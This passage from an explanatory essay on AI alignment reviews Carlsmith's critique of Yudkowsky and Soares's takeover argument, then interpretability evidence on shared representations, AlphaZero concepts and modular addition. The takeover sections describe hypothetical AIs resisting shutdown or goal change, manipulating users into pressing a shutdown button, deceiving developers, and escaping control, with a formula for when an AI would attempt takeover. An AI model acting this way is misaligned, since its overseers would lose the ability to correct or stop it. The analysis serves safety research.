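| Asymmetry (21–22) | Irrelevant, and in some tension | Irrelevant, and in some tension | Helpful | Irrelevant |
| Correction (23–24) | Helpful | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
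| Inspection (25–27) | Helpful | Helpful | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Outputs (28–31) | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Helpful | Irrelevant |
| Imitation (32) | Irrelevant | Needed | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Translation (33) | Needed | Helpful | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

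## Whether strange goals are enough for catastrophe

None of the premises in Yudkowsky's 2022 list needs alien goals, but a later version of his argument begins with them. It appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that he and Soares published in 2025. Joe Carlsmith examined its central argument that November in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, shortly before he took a job at the AI company Anthropic. He reconstructs it roughly as follows:

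1. Present methods will produce AIs with a complex tangle of strange drives, which happened to lead to high scores in training.
2. What such an AI wants most is a world that people would consider basically worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI of this kind could take over the world and reshape it to get what it wants most.

If all three are true, building superintelligence with present methods ends in a world without human value.

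Carlsmith is unsure about the first premise. Language models learn from human writing first, so they have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before later training shapes how they act, and those concepts may become part of the models' motives. Natural selection could not shape human motives this way, because people had no concept of genetic fitness until recently. But he thinks the motives of present systems might well look very strange if anyone understood them, and he mostly grants the premise to see what follows.

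He uses "human-like" unusually, to describe any motive that consists of human concepts. A paperclip maximizer therefore has a human-like motive as long as it means by "paperclip" what people mean. His "alien motivations" cover alien representations as well as alien goals. His two main conclusions, that alien motives are neither necessary nor sufficient for the argument, hold for both.

### Slightly wrong goals

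Carlsmith regards the book's argument as a special case of an older one. We can replace the tangle of strange drives with "motivations that aren't exactly right" without changing the other premises. The older argument depends on value fragility, the idea that a powerful optimizer with slightly wrong values would produce a world people would find almost worthless. On this view, a nearly human goal could do as much damage as a strange one.

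Suppose a programmer tells an AI what people enjoy but forgets about boredom. The AI has to plan 100 days for someone with ten possible activities. The first day of an activity gives this person 10 points of enjoyment, or 11 if the activity is golf. Each further day of the same activity gives half as much as the one before. Ten days of each activity would be worth about 202 points. But the AI's instructions leave out the halving, so it counts each day of golf as 11 points and each day of anything else as 10. It calculates 1,010 points for ten days of each activity and 1,100 for 100 days of golf. It picks golf, and the person gets 22 points.

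The mistake does little harm while the AI has little power. If the AI can change only one day of a sensible schedule, it might replace the tenth day of painting with an eleventh day of golf, and the person loses about a hundredth of a point. If it can arrange ten thousand days and choose from a thousand activities, the best schedule is worth nearly 20,000 points, but the AI still chooses golf every day, for a total of 22. Its goal is almost human even so, since it gets only one fact about enjoyment wrong.

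The AI goes to an extreme because its score rises by the same amount with every day of golf. Yudkowsky and Soares make the general point on their book's website, in *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* They cite a linear programming theorem, which implies that if a score is a weighted sum and the options form a region with straight edges, some corner of the region has the highest score. They also quote Stuart Russell, co-author of a well-known AI textbook, who says an optimizer will often push the variables its objective ignores to extreme values. In the golf example, the ignored variable is repetition.

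Carlsmith accepts the broad conclusion for AIs that pursue long-term outcomes as hard as they can, but he thinks nobody has worked out the theory rigorously, and he finds the appeal to linear functions insufficient. The details make a large difference. If the AI gives nine tenths of the weight to the faulty count and one tenth to the person's real enjoyment, a first day of painting now scores 10 and another day of golf about 9.9, so the AI schedules every other activity once and fills the remaining days with golf. The person gets 112 points, more than half the maximum. Carlsmith allows an exception for AIs like this one, which give some weight to exactly the right thing. He also makes exceptions for values that are mainly about preventing something specific, such as suffering, and for "nice" values, which include some concern for what others value. He adds that niceness might also have to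 be exactly right if an AI pursued it hard enough.

Carlsmith points out that the usual arguments for value fragility also imply the same divergence between two people with slightly different psychologies, or between one person's younger and older self. Anyone who accepts these arguments should therefore worry about a human with unlimited power, or explain why an AI is different. One explanation he suggests is that AIs differ from people far more than people differ from one another.

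The argument does not need alien goals if value is very fragile, but they make it easier to accept if value is less fragile. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says the book does not rely much on value fragility because present technology is too crude to produce goals that are only slightly wrong. He expects developers to get parts of the goal roughly right on the training data, but he expects the outcomes that score highest outside that data to be very different from what they hoped. If the error is that large, the second premise can be true even if small errors are harmless.

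The economist Robin Hanson puts more emphasis on unpredictability. In his review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, he paraphrases the book's core argument as the claim that training a mind tells you little about what it will want outside training. For example, it would have been very hard to predict that people would like ice cream or that peacocks would like giant tails. On this reading, the problem is that an AI's wants may change in ways nobody can foresee, whether or not the new wants are alien.

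### From wanting to taking over

An AI might prefer a worthless world and still never try to create one. Yudkowsky and Soares use instrumental convergence to argue that it would try. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post that reprints part of the online supplement to their book, applies the idea to preserving the goal itself, as well as to survival and resources. An AI that wants as many titanium cubes as possible will get fewer if somebody changes what it wants, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Similarly, a person would refuse a pill that would make them want to murder people, even though they would enjoy the murders after taking it.

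Carlsmith argues that even an AI with exactly the right long-term values would have a reason to take over, because it could do more good with more power. The incentive comes from caring about long-term outcomes, and what the AI cares about determines how good or bad the world would be after a takeover.

Whether the AI acts on this incentive depends, in Carlsmith's account, on four things. They are how satisfied it is with its best permitted option, how much it wants the power, how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt, and how averse it is to the methods. In rough symbols, it attempts a takeover if

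pW + (1 − p)F − I > S

where p is its chance of success, W and F are how much it values success and failure, I is its aversion to the methods, and S is the value of its best permitted option. If success is certain and the AI has no aversion to the methods, this reduces to W > S, so the slightest preference for its own world is enough. Carlsmith thinks the book generally assumes something close to this. So does the forum post *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, which predicts that systems able to out-plot people would act on "the tiniest of differences" in values. But if S is 100, W is 101 and F is 0, the AI needs a better than 99 percent chance of success before it will try. If W is 1,000, anything above 10 percent will do.

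The book argues that an AI with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, which would make it ambitious because it could always use a little more matter and energy. Carlsmith objects that an alien AI might have one strange goal instead of many, and that even if one of its preferences favours a takeover, its other motives may outweigh that one. He is more worried that developers will create ambitious AIs on purpose, because people will want systems that can achieve results over several years, though he sees much less commercial demand for an AI that cares about the entire future of the universe.

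These objections are strongest for AIs of intermediate ability, since people can still limit what such systems can do. Carlsmith hopes to use these AIs for research on aligning their successors. A superintelligence might well be able to take over easily, and then even a weak preference could be enough for catastrophe.

### Odd behaviour on the inputs that matter

An AI that could gain from a takeover might still refuse to attempt one. Carlsmith wants AIs to judge actions as well as outcomes. A person who objects to lying may refuse to lie today even if this leads to five lies next week, because they are not trying to minimize the number of lies in the world. An AI could refuse to resist shutdown in the same way.

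Carlsmith argues that alien motives need not undermine this refusal. An AI with alien motives will behave oddly on some possible inputs. For a catastrophe, it must behave oddly on inputs it actually receives that give it a real chance to seize power, and the odd behaviour must be an attempt to seize it. Alien motives alone don't guarantee either condition.

Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. If a commitment to honesty would keep an AI safe, a commitment to schmonesty might too, because the two concepts may also agree in the dangerous cases. Two honest people can disagree about what honesty requires in a far-fetched hypothetical, yet we can often trust both. Carlsmith also compares alien motives to image classifiers, which can be reliable in practice even though doctored pictures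 lead them to make mistakes that no person would make.

The risk from a slightly wrong concept also depends on the task. An AI can have a slightly wrong concept of a cat and still recognize cats in unfamiliar photographs. If it has to produce the most catlike image possible, it will search through far more possibilities and is more likely to find one where its concept is wrong. Carlsmith thinks corrigibility is more like recognizing cats, because the AI only has to recognize rogue actions and reject them. Even if it did look for the most schmonest action, that action might be peculiar without being an attempt to gain power. Long-term goals are more dangerous because power helps with almost all of them.

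The pessimistic argument therefore depends on what Carlsmith calls the fragility of corrigibility. This is the claim that if one set of decision rules makes an advanced AI corrigible, a slightly different set that leads to identical behaviour in training will probably lead to a catastrophic attempt to seize power. Carlsmith considers the arguments for value fragility underdeveloped, and he has not seen even a comparable argument for the fragility of corrigibility. That is a gap in the book's case, but it is only weak evidence that corrigibility is robust, and present systems have had few chances to seize power.

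### Why a refusal might not hold

Yudkowsky and Soares do not seem to have published a direct reply, although Carlsmith thanks Soares for extensive discussion of some of the issues. Their existing work contains several answers.

One is that extreme cases will become normal. On the book's website, they extend the point about new options in item 12, arguing that a superintelligence would constantly be in situations unlike its training. If this is right, Carlsmith can take little comfort from an AI that behaves oddly only on unusual inputs. He replies that developers could increase an AI's abilities while it has no dangerous options, test it at the new level, and only then give it more freedom. That would make the final step smaller, but it takes time and care, and every leading developer would have to do it. One commenter on his essay suggests that a developer who could safely build an AI with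 long-term goals might have a reason to do so, to stop others from building one unsafely.

Carlsmith and Yudkowsky's more fundamental disagreement is about items 23 and 24 of *AGI Ruin*. Both think present techniques cannot produce a "Sovereign", Yudkowsky's name for an AI with values so good that it needs no correction, and Carlsmith doesn't want anyone to try. They disagree about the alternative, a corrigible AI, which Yudkowsky considers less hopeless but "still lethally unworkable".

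*Corrigibility and the Frontiers of AI Alignment* (2026) describes the basic difficulty in correcting an AI. Developers who may have got its preferences wrong want to be able to change them, but the AI judges the change by the preferences it already has. Carlsmith notes that accepting correction is not the same as being safe. Most people would resist being killed or brainwashed, yet they are not trying to wipe out humanity. An AI could in principle be safe in the same way, though its mistakes would be harder to fix.

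In item 23, Yudkowsky calls corrigibility "anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning", which is reasoning that chooses actions for their results. The online supplement explains that an AI becomes good at hard problems by learning to find strategies its programmers did not expect and to get around obstacles. People's ability to interrupt its work is another obstacle, and the habits of thought that solve a difficult engineering problem also help it get around the programmers. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* records a similar view from Soares, who sees a deep tension between making an AI capable of original insights and not training it to seek things like power before it reliably avoids dangerous actions. He does not think the problem is necessarily impossible.

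Yudkowsky adds in item 23 that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried and failed to describe an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown. In the simplest attempt the supplement describes, an AI scores outcomes with one function, U1, until someone presses a button, and with another, U2, afterward. U1 might reward following instructions, and U2 might reward shutting down cleanly. An AI that is maximizing U1 will try to stop people from pressing the button, because that would lower its U1 score.

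An obvious solution is to use one combined function, which equals U1 if nobody has pressed the button and U2 if somebody has. But if the AI expects 60 points from working and 80 from shutting down, it now wants people to press the button and may frighten them into doing so. If the designers rescale the functions so that it expects 60 from each, it will again want to be shut down as soon as the work goes badly and its expected score from working falls to 40. Another proposal turned out to be equivalent to making the AI believe that nobody can ever press the button. This gives the AI a reason to terrify its users into pressing the button after every setback, because it would then conclude that setbacks can't happen, since they would lead to a press it believes is impossible.

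The institute held workshops with several mathematicians, but nobody found a good solution. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the problem has had far less attention than string theory, but they take the repeated failures as a sign that an AI good at planning will not naturally be easy to correct.

Carlsmith thinks research on corrigibility has focused too much on agents that maximize one consistent function over time. An AI that refused to resist shutdown in the way an honest person refuses to lie would not fit that description. He is also sceptical of the mathematical arguments that capable agents must work this way. Time does not appear in the theorems, so they do not seem to rule out an agent whose utility function changes from one moment to the next.

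But he does not claim to have solved the problem. If people tell an AI to make money without breaking the law, obeying the law will sometimes get in the way of making money. An AI that must not lie may find a misleading plan that does not quite count as lying, a difficulty known as the nearest unblocked neighbour. If its aversion to lying is too weak, it will lie when the stakes are high enough, and if too strong, it may be too cautious to be useful. One commenter doubts that present training would make such rules a deep part of an AI's motivation. People often follow norms because of how they see themselves, whereas an AI trained mainly to get results might treat the rules as an external constraint.

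These are serious objections to Carlsmith's approach, but most do not depend on AI being alien. Making money within the law is an ordinary human aim, and the button puzzle arises even if U1 rewards obedience. Carlsmith says that, according to the traditional argument, even an AI that perfectly followed human moral ideals would find an acceptable way to take over if it had enough routes available.

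Alienness matters more to the supplement's prediction that training for corrigibility will produce "brittle proxies", which look right in training but point in a subtly wrong direction. Carlsmith agrees that such proxies are harder to deal with if an AI's concepts are unfamiliar. If an AI cares about honesty, people can predict what it will do in a new case by asking what honesty requires, but they have less to go on if it cares about an unfamiliar variant, "schmonesty". He also thinks a tangle of alien drives is one likely way for an AI to acquire a long-term goal and start deceiving its developers about how it will behave later. Although he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, he finds relying on such systems "extremely scary" and wants researchers to find an alternative before anyone builds a superintelligence.

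Unfamiliar motives make a bad surprise more likely, but an AI can also be dangerous in a predictable way. Another commenter on the essay imagines an AI whose only goal is to maximize its reward, and which therefore behaves well until it is clever enough to escape control. The commenter concludes that an AI's goals predict its future behaviour better than how well it has generalized so far.

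## Evidence from comparing internal representations

Wentworth's hopes depend on AI systems sharing human concepts, and Carlsmith finds systems without them much harder to trust. Researchers can test for shared concepts more directly than for goals, because they can record a network's activations on many inputs and compare them with another network's activations, with human-supplied labels, or with activity in a human brain.

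Researchers can't compare two networks number by number. One network may produce 768 numbers for each input and another 4,096, and even in networks of the same size, the twelfth number in one has no special connection to the twelfth in the other. But each list of numbers marks a point in a space with that many dimensions, so researchers can compare which inputs lie close together in each network's space. If both networks put dogs near wolves and far from trucks, their representations have something in common.

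### Counting shared neighbours

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compares networks using a score based on nearest neighbours. The score is the fraction of an input's k closest inputs in one network that are also among its k closest in the other, averaged over all inputs. It runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose one network has learned from photographs and another from captions, and each places five things along a line. Real networks use far more dimensions, but the counting works in the same way. With k = 2, the result might be:

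| Item | Position in photo network | Two nearest | Position in caption network | Two nearest | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | wolf, cat | 0 | cat, wolf | 2 |
| Wolf | 1 | dog, cat | 5 | cat, dog | 2 |
| Cat | 3 | wolf, dog | 2 | dog, wolf | 2 |
| Car | 10 | truck, cat | 50 | truck, wolf | 1 |
| Truck | 12 | car, cat | 90 | car, wolf | 1 |

Eight of the ten neighbours match, so the score is 0.8. Two unrelated networks would average 0.5, because each list contains two of the four other items, so 0.8 shows less agreement than it seems to. With n inputs and k neighbours per list, the chance score is k/(n − 1). If we count only the nearest neighbour, the score drops to 0.4, against 0.25 by chance. The photo network puts the dog closest to the wolf, which looks similar, while the caption network puts it closest to the cat, perhaps because people write about both as pets.

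The score also ignores distances. The car and the truck are neighbours in both networks, but they are twice as far apart as the dog and the wolf in the photo network and eight times as far apart in the caption network.

### The claim that networks converge

Huh and colleagues propose that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. They call this the platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's comparison of what people perceive to shadows on the wall of a cave. In their analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and networks that learn from either should arrive at the same description of the world behind them. The idea is close to natural abstraction, but Huh and colleagues support it with measurements.

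Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those able to solve many tasks represented images more alike than the weaker ones did. They then gave images from Wikipedia to vision networks and their captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often captions it represented as similar belonged to images that the vision networks also represented as similar. But the highest alignment score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether this means strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

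They also cite experiments that join two networks. In 2022, Merullo and colleagues connected a vision network to a language model with a single linear map, and the combined system was good at captioning images and answering questions about them. This is useful evidence because the language model had to use the vision network's representations, which a similarity score doesn't test.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also derive convergence mathematically for an idealized case, in which a network learns to distinguish pairs of things that occur close together from random pairs. The network does best when the similarity it assigns to two things equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more often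 they occur together than chance would predict. For example, if the sea appears in 2 percent of scenes and a beach in 1 percent, chance would put them together in 0.02 percent. If they appear together in 0.5 percent, the ratio is 25 and its natural logarithm is about 3.2. This ratio depends on the scenes, not on how they are recorded, so a network trained on photographs and one trained on text would learn the same similarities.

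The derivation assumes that photographs and text each record events completely, which they don't. Huh and colleagues point out that an image can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". In line with their theory, more detailed captions gave better alignment between vision and language networks. They also say convergence may have a less interesting explanation, since AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and may be steering their systems towards humanlike representations. They do not expect convergence from systems built for a single narrow task, where a shortcut may work better than a general picture of the world.

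### A correction for size

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can also look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One reason is width, the number of activations recorded for each input. Some measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole pattern of similarities between inputs at once. Even two unrelated networks get a CKA score above zero, and the score rises as width increases relative to the number of inputs.

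The other reason is that deeper networks have more opportunities to match by chance. A network processes its input in successive layers, and researchers don't know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they usually try every pair and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the data so that images no longer go with their own captions. They then recompute the score, including the search for the best pair of layers, and repeat this many times. The level that only about 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed becomes the new zero:

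calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Anything below the threshold counts as zero. An observed score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5, but about 0.56 if the threshold is 0.1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language networks, using 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 afterwards, and they found no systematic increase in CKA with model size. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85, but the networks did not agree on the distances between close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, named after Plato's student Aristotle, that networks converge on which things are near each other.

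The score of 0.16 comes from comparing each input's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 inputs, where chance would give about 0.01. The best pair of networks therefore shared roughly 1.6 neighbours out of ten, compared with 0.1 for unrelated networks. This is well above chance, though more than eight in ten neighbours still differed.

Researchers still disagree about global convergence. In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the global trend can disappear because of how the calibration handles the maximum over layers, so they consider the question open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that the earlier comparison of local and global measures changed two things at once. The local measure captured which items are related, while the global measures also depended on the numerical distances between them. Two maps,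 for example, can both put Paris closer to London than to Rome but give different mileages. When the paper separates relations from distances, agreement about relations extends to the global structure, but agreement about distances weakens at both scales as the test becomes stricter.

The neighbour result holds up in all of these papers, and it is some evidence against the idea that every network develops its own way of dividing up the world. But it only compares networks with each other, and as Pierucci and colleagues point out, two networks could share a distinction that people don't make.

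*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structures do not settle what networks represent, citing a philosophical puzzle called the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state occurs when a network sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow on a dark night. The state might mean "horse", in which case the network makes mistakes at night, or "horse or badly lit cow", in which case it makes none. A second network with the same state would have the same ambiguity. The paper suggests examining what the system uses the state for.

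### Comparisons with the human brain

To compare a network with people directly, researchers can record brain activity while volunteers look at pictures or read sentences, and give the network the same material. They then compare which items produce similar responses in the brain with which do so in the network, or fit a statistical model that predicts the brain responses from the network's activations and test it on new material. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if brains and networks are both approaching the same picture of reality, larger models should match brains better than smaller ones, and so should models trained on a wider range of tasks or on several kinds of data.

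Networks trained on images match people's visual representations much better if their training also includes language, according to a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025) cites this study and argues that a vocabulary is a stock of abstractions, such as exact numbers, that people worked out over generations and very few could invent alone. A system that has to predict text gets these abstractions without having to invent them.

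If they are right, a language model may resemble people because it learned from them, so the resemblance would be poor evidence that all capable minds end up with the same concepts. It would still be evidence against alien representations in language models, the systems item 33 is about.

The main objection to brain comparisons is that a good statistical fit can be too easy to achieve. A network supplies thousands of activations as predictors, while researchers can show a volunteer only a limited number of pictures. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper, cited by Gröger and colleagues, that a good score may therefore not single out the networks that work like brains. The ranking of networks can also change with the choice of similarity measure. Even a sound prediction shows only that the activations contain the relevant information in some form. The network may organize that information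 differently and may have many other distinctions that the brain lacks.

Some linguists also object, based on Marr's levels, that although language models produce humanlike language, this is little evidence of how people process it. Replying to these and other critics in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) agree that the differences matter. But they note that different architectures can arrive at similar representations, and they think such shared representations make good hypotheses about the brain. They also cite experiments in which language models represent the nested structure of sentences, sometimes in a form that carries over between languages, although the models do not always generalize as people seem to.

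### Concepts in a chess program

AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, is a useful contrast with language models because it learned by playing against itself, without training on any human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations.

Researchers used probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. A probe is a simple statistical model that predicts a property, such as the safety of the king, from the network's activations. The researchers fitted the probes to positions labelled by people, then tested them on new positions. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could recover many human concepts accurately. This is better evidence for convergence than the same result in a language model, because AlphaZero did not learn from human games. But people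 invented the rules of chess, and every game ends with a clear result. The argument about items 21 and 22 suggests that machines and people should agree most under these conditions.

A later study looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, began with positions where two versions of the program preferred different moves. One version was 75 rating points stronger, so these positions were likely to involve things it had learned late. In each position, the search prefers one line of play to others. The researchers assumed that some concept explains this preference, and that the concept corresponds to a direction v in the space of activations. They looked for a v such that

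v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a worse one. In other words, the concept should be at least as strongly present in the line AlphaZero chose. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.) Many directions can satisfy these conditions, so they chose the one with the smallest total of absolute values, which tends to set most of the entries to zero.

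They then applied two filters. The first kept only teachable concepts. They took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. This removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. The second filter kept only novel concepts. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and 17,184 from human games through the network, and kept a concept only if it could consistently be reconstructed better from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. Of a thousand candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

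Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each first attempted puzzles based on three or four of these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The grandmasters received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

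| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 percent to 47 percent. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three, and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The advanced pawn exposes Black's king, so the extra bishop move is not the waste of time it appears to be. Later in the same line, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which leaves White better if the pawn is on h6 but lost otherwise. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the way AlphaZero combined such ideas surprised the grandmaster.

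Another concept, which gives space and active pieces priority over regaining material or protecting the king, was harder to learn. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the fuller version of the paper, describes a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move before the training but missed it on a new puzzle afterwards. The researchers suggest that human players learn general principles that limit which ideas they consider in a given position, whereas AlphaZero was never taught any.

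The experiment was small and had no control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to expect strange answers. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it less likely with players who look for unobvious moves all the time. The novelty test measures only what is unusual in human games as AlphaZero's network represents them, so an idea could pass the test even if a human player had already had it.

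Still, this is the best available example of concepts that are unfamiliar but translatable. People could learn to use at least some of them from a handful of examples, even though the researchers could describe one only as "roughly dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". But the experiment could hardly have found an untranslatable concept, because the researchers kept only concepts that another network could learn and that correspond to a single direction in the activations. The discarded candidates were not necessarily alien either, since many may have applied to just one position.

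### What a model can put into words

Language models allow another kind of test because they produce language. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian Lens, a method for finding patterns of activity that make particular words more likely later in the model's output. They call the set of these verbalizable representations J-space. Pierucci and colleagues describe J-space as a form of global workspace that takes up a specific part of the model's internal activity, distinct from the broader system of representations around it.

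Researchers may be able to describe patterns outside J-space that the model never turns into words, so not everything outside J-space should be counted as alien. Psychologists can similarly study how people recognize faces and describe parts of the process, even though people can't report it themselves. The share of activity inside J-space is therefore at best a minimum for the share that people could understand.

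Natural Language Autoencoders measure more directly how well activations translate into language. They turn a set of activations into a description in ordinary language, then reconstruct the activations from that description. The quality of the reconstruction indicates how much information the description preserved. A poor reconstruction may mean that words cannot express the content, or only that the description was bad.

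Sparse autoencoders, another common tool, don't require words in their first step. They learn a large dictionary of patterns and rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few entries. The dictionary can have more entries than the network has dimensions, because a network can store many features in overlapping directions if few of them are active at once. Researchers then try to name each entry by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

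A dictionary entry with a convincing name may not be a distinction the network relies on. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments on artificial languages in which Menon and colleagues found that some entries matched meaningful features of the input but had little effect on the network's computation. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the dictionary. To establish what a network uses, researchers have to intervene on its activations or trace the circuits that process them.

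### Distinctions that nobody can describe

Pierucci and colleagues are interested in distinctions that a model represents and uses but that people cannot adequately relate to their own concepts. They call these xeno-representations, which are alien in the sense used here. The question is whether trained models have any.

Their cardinality argument shows that if a network has infinitely many possible internal states, many properties of those states have no finite description. Each property divides the states into those that have it and those that don't, and Cantor's theorem implies that there are too many such divisions to put in a numbered list, even an infinite one. Finite descriptions can all go in such a list, whether they are in English, mathematics or computer code, so there are too few of them to cover every property.

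Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't show that any trained model uses such a property. Most of the divisions are arbitrary. The argument would apply equally to a thermometer whose reading could take any value in a continuous range, though nobody thinks a thermometer has alien concepts.

Real networks also have a finite number of states, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Ten on-off units have 1,024 possible states and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible properties, a number with 309 digits. Each of those properties has a finite description, if only a list of the states that have it. A network's program and weights already completely describe any distinction it computes. That description is far too long and complex for a person to understand, and we can't work out how often a shorter one exists by counting infinities.

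So whether xeno-representations exist is an empirical question, and Pierucci and colleagues propose a programme for investigating it. They imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that doesn't resolve as expected, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. "Violated expectation" roughly covers these cases, but the model might be tracking something more exact. A person who saw enough examples might learn to sort new ones correctly without a name for the category, as the grandmasters seem to have done, in which case the feature would be unfamiliar rather than untranslatable.

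### Why researchers keep finding familiar concepts

Networks could contain many strange distinctions, yet researchers mostly report familiar ones. Pierucci and colleagues compare this puzzle to the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why nobody has seen any aliens. They attribute it to methods that favour familiar concepts. A probe for truthfulness needs examples that people have labelled true or false, so it can only find truthfulness or something that correlates with it. Sparse autoencoders don't need such labels, but researchers usually judge the learned features by whether they can name them, which reintroduces the bias.

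If a researcher probes a network for 50 human concepts and finds 45, that is evidence against the claim that nothing in the network would translate. But it is almost no evidence of how much else the network contains, because the probes test only for those 50 concepts. This gap does not support the alien view either, since a search that could not have found something strange gives no reason to believe that it is there.

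The nearest-neighbour score avoids part of the problem because it requires no labels. But people still choose the inputs, and Wikipedia's images and captions cover things that people thought worth photographing and describing. Yudkowsky expects the largest differences in reflective concepts such as corrigibility, so photographs of dogs and trucks can't settle his disagreement with Wentworth. A more relevant experiment would give a model descriptions of an assistant accepting, evading or resisting correction, and check whether it groups them as people do.

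### The same concepts with opposite goals

Two systems could have identical representations and still have different goals. Suppose someone wrote a program that used AlphaZero's network but always played the move the network rated worst. This program would try to lose, whereas AlphaZero tries to win. Given the same position, the network would produce the same activations in both programs, so every method in this section would find their representations identical.

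Strange concepts can also serve ordinary goals. For example, a program could use an idea that no grandmaster has ever had to win at chess.

Shared concepts would make Wentworth's translation problem less severe, but a model may have a concept of human welfare only because the concept helps it predict what people write. To show that the concept is part of a goal, researchers would need evidence that the model uses it to choose between outcomes.

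## Evidence from reverse-engineered computations

Two networks can represent things in the same way and still do different things with them, so researchers also try to describe the steps between input and output in a way a person can follow. Access to every parameter and activation does not provide that description. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) compares this access to having a perfect map of someone's brain and an electrode on every neuron, which would still leave a neuroscientist without an explanation.

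Researchers test a proposed explanation by interfering with the network. In ablation, they delete a component, for example by setting its activations to zero, and check whether the network loses the ability the component was supposed to provide. In patching, they copy activations from a run on one question into a run on another. For example, if the copied activations represent Texas, the network should continue as though the second question were about Texas. A pattern that only accompanies the computation would usually fail both tests.

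### Addition on a circle

The best-understood example is a small network that does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one on addition that wraps at 113, so that 50 + 80 gives 17. The network turns the numbers into angles, whereas a person would add them to get 130 and then subtract 113.

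The network represents each number a as the angle 2πka/113, where k is a fixed frequency. These angles can be pictured as positions on a dial with 113 marks. If k is 14, each number is 14 marks further around the dial than the one before, so 50 is on mark 22 and 80 is on mark 103. Adding the two angles gives mark 125, which is mark 12 after a full turn. The number 17, which is 50 + 80 modulo 113, is also on mark 12.

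The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, and adds angles using a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then gives every candidate answer c a score, which is highest when the candidate's angle matches the sum:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The sum runs over five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Here are the scores of three candidates for 50 + 80:

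| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

One frequency would not be enough. With k = 14 alone, 25 scores 0.998 and almost ties with the right answer, but k = 35 counts heavily against it. (The table leaves out the weight that the real network gives to each frequency.)

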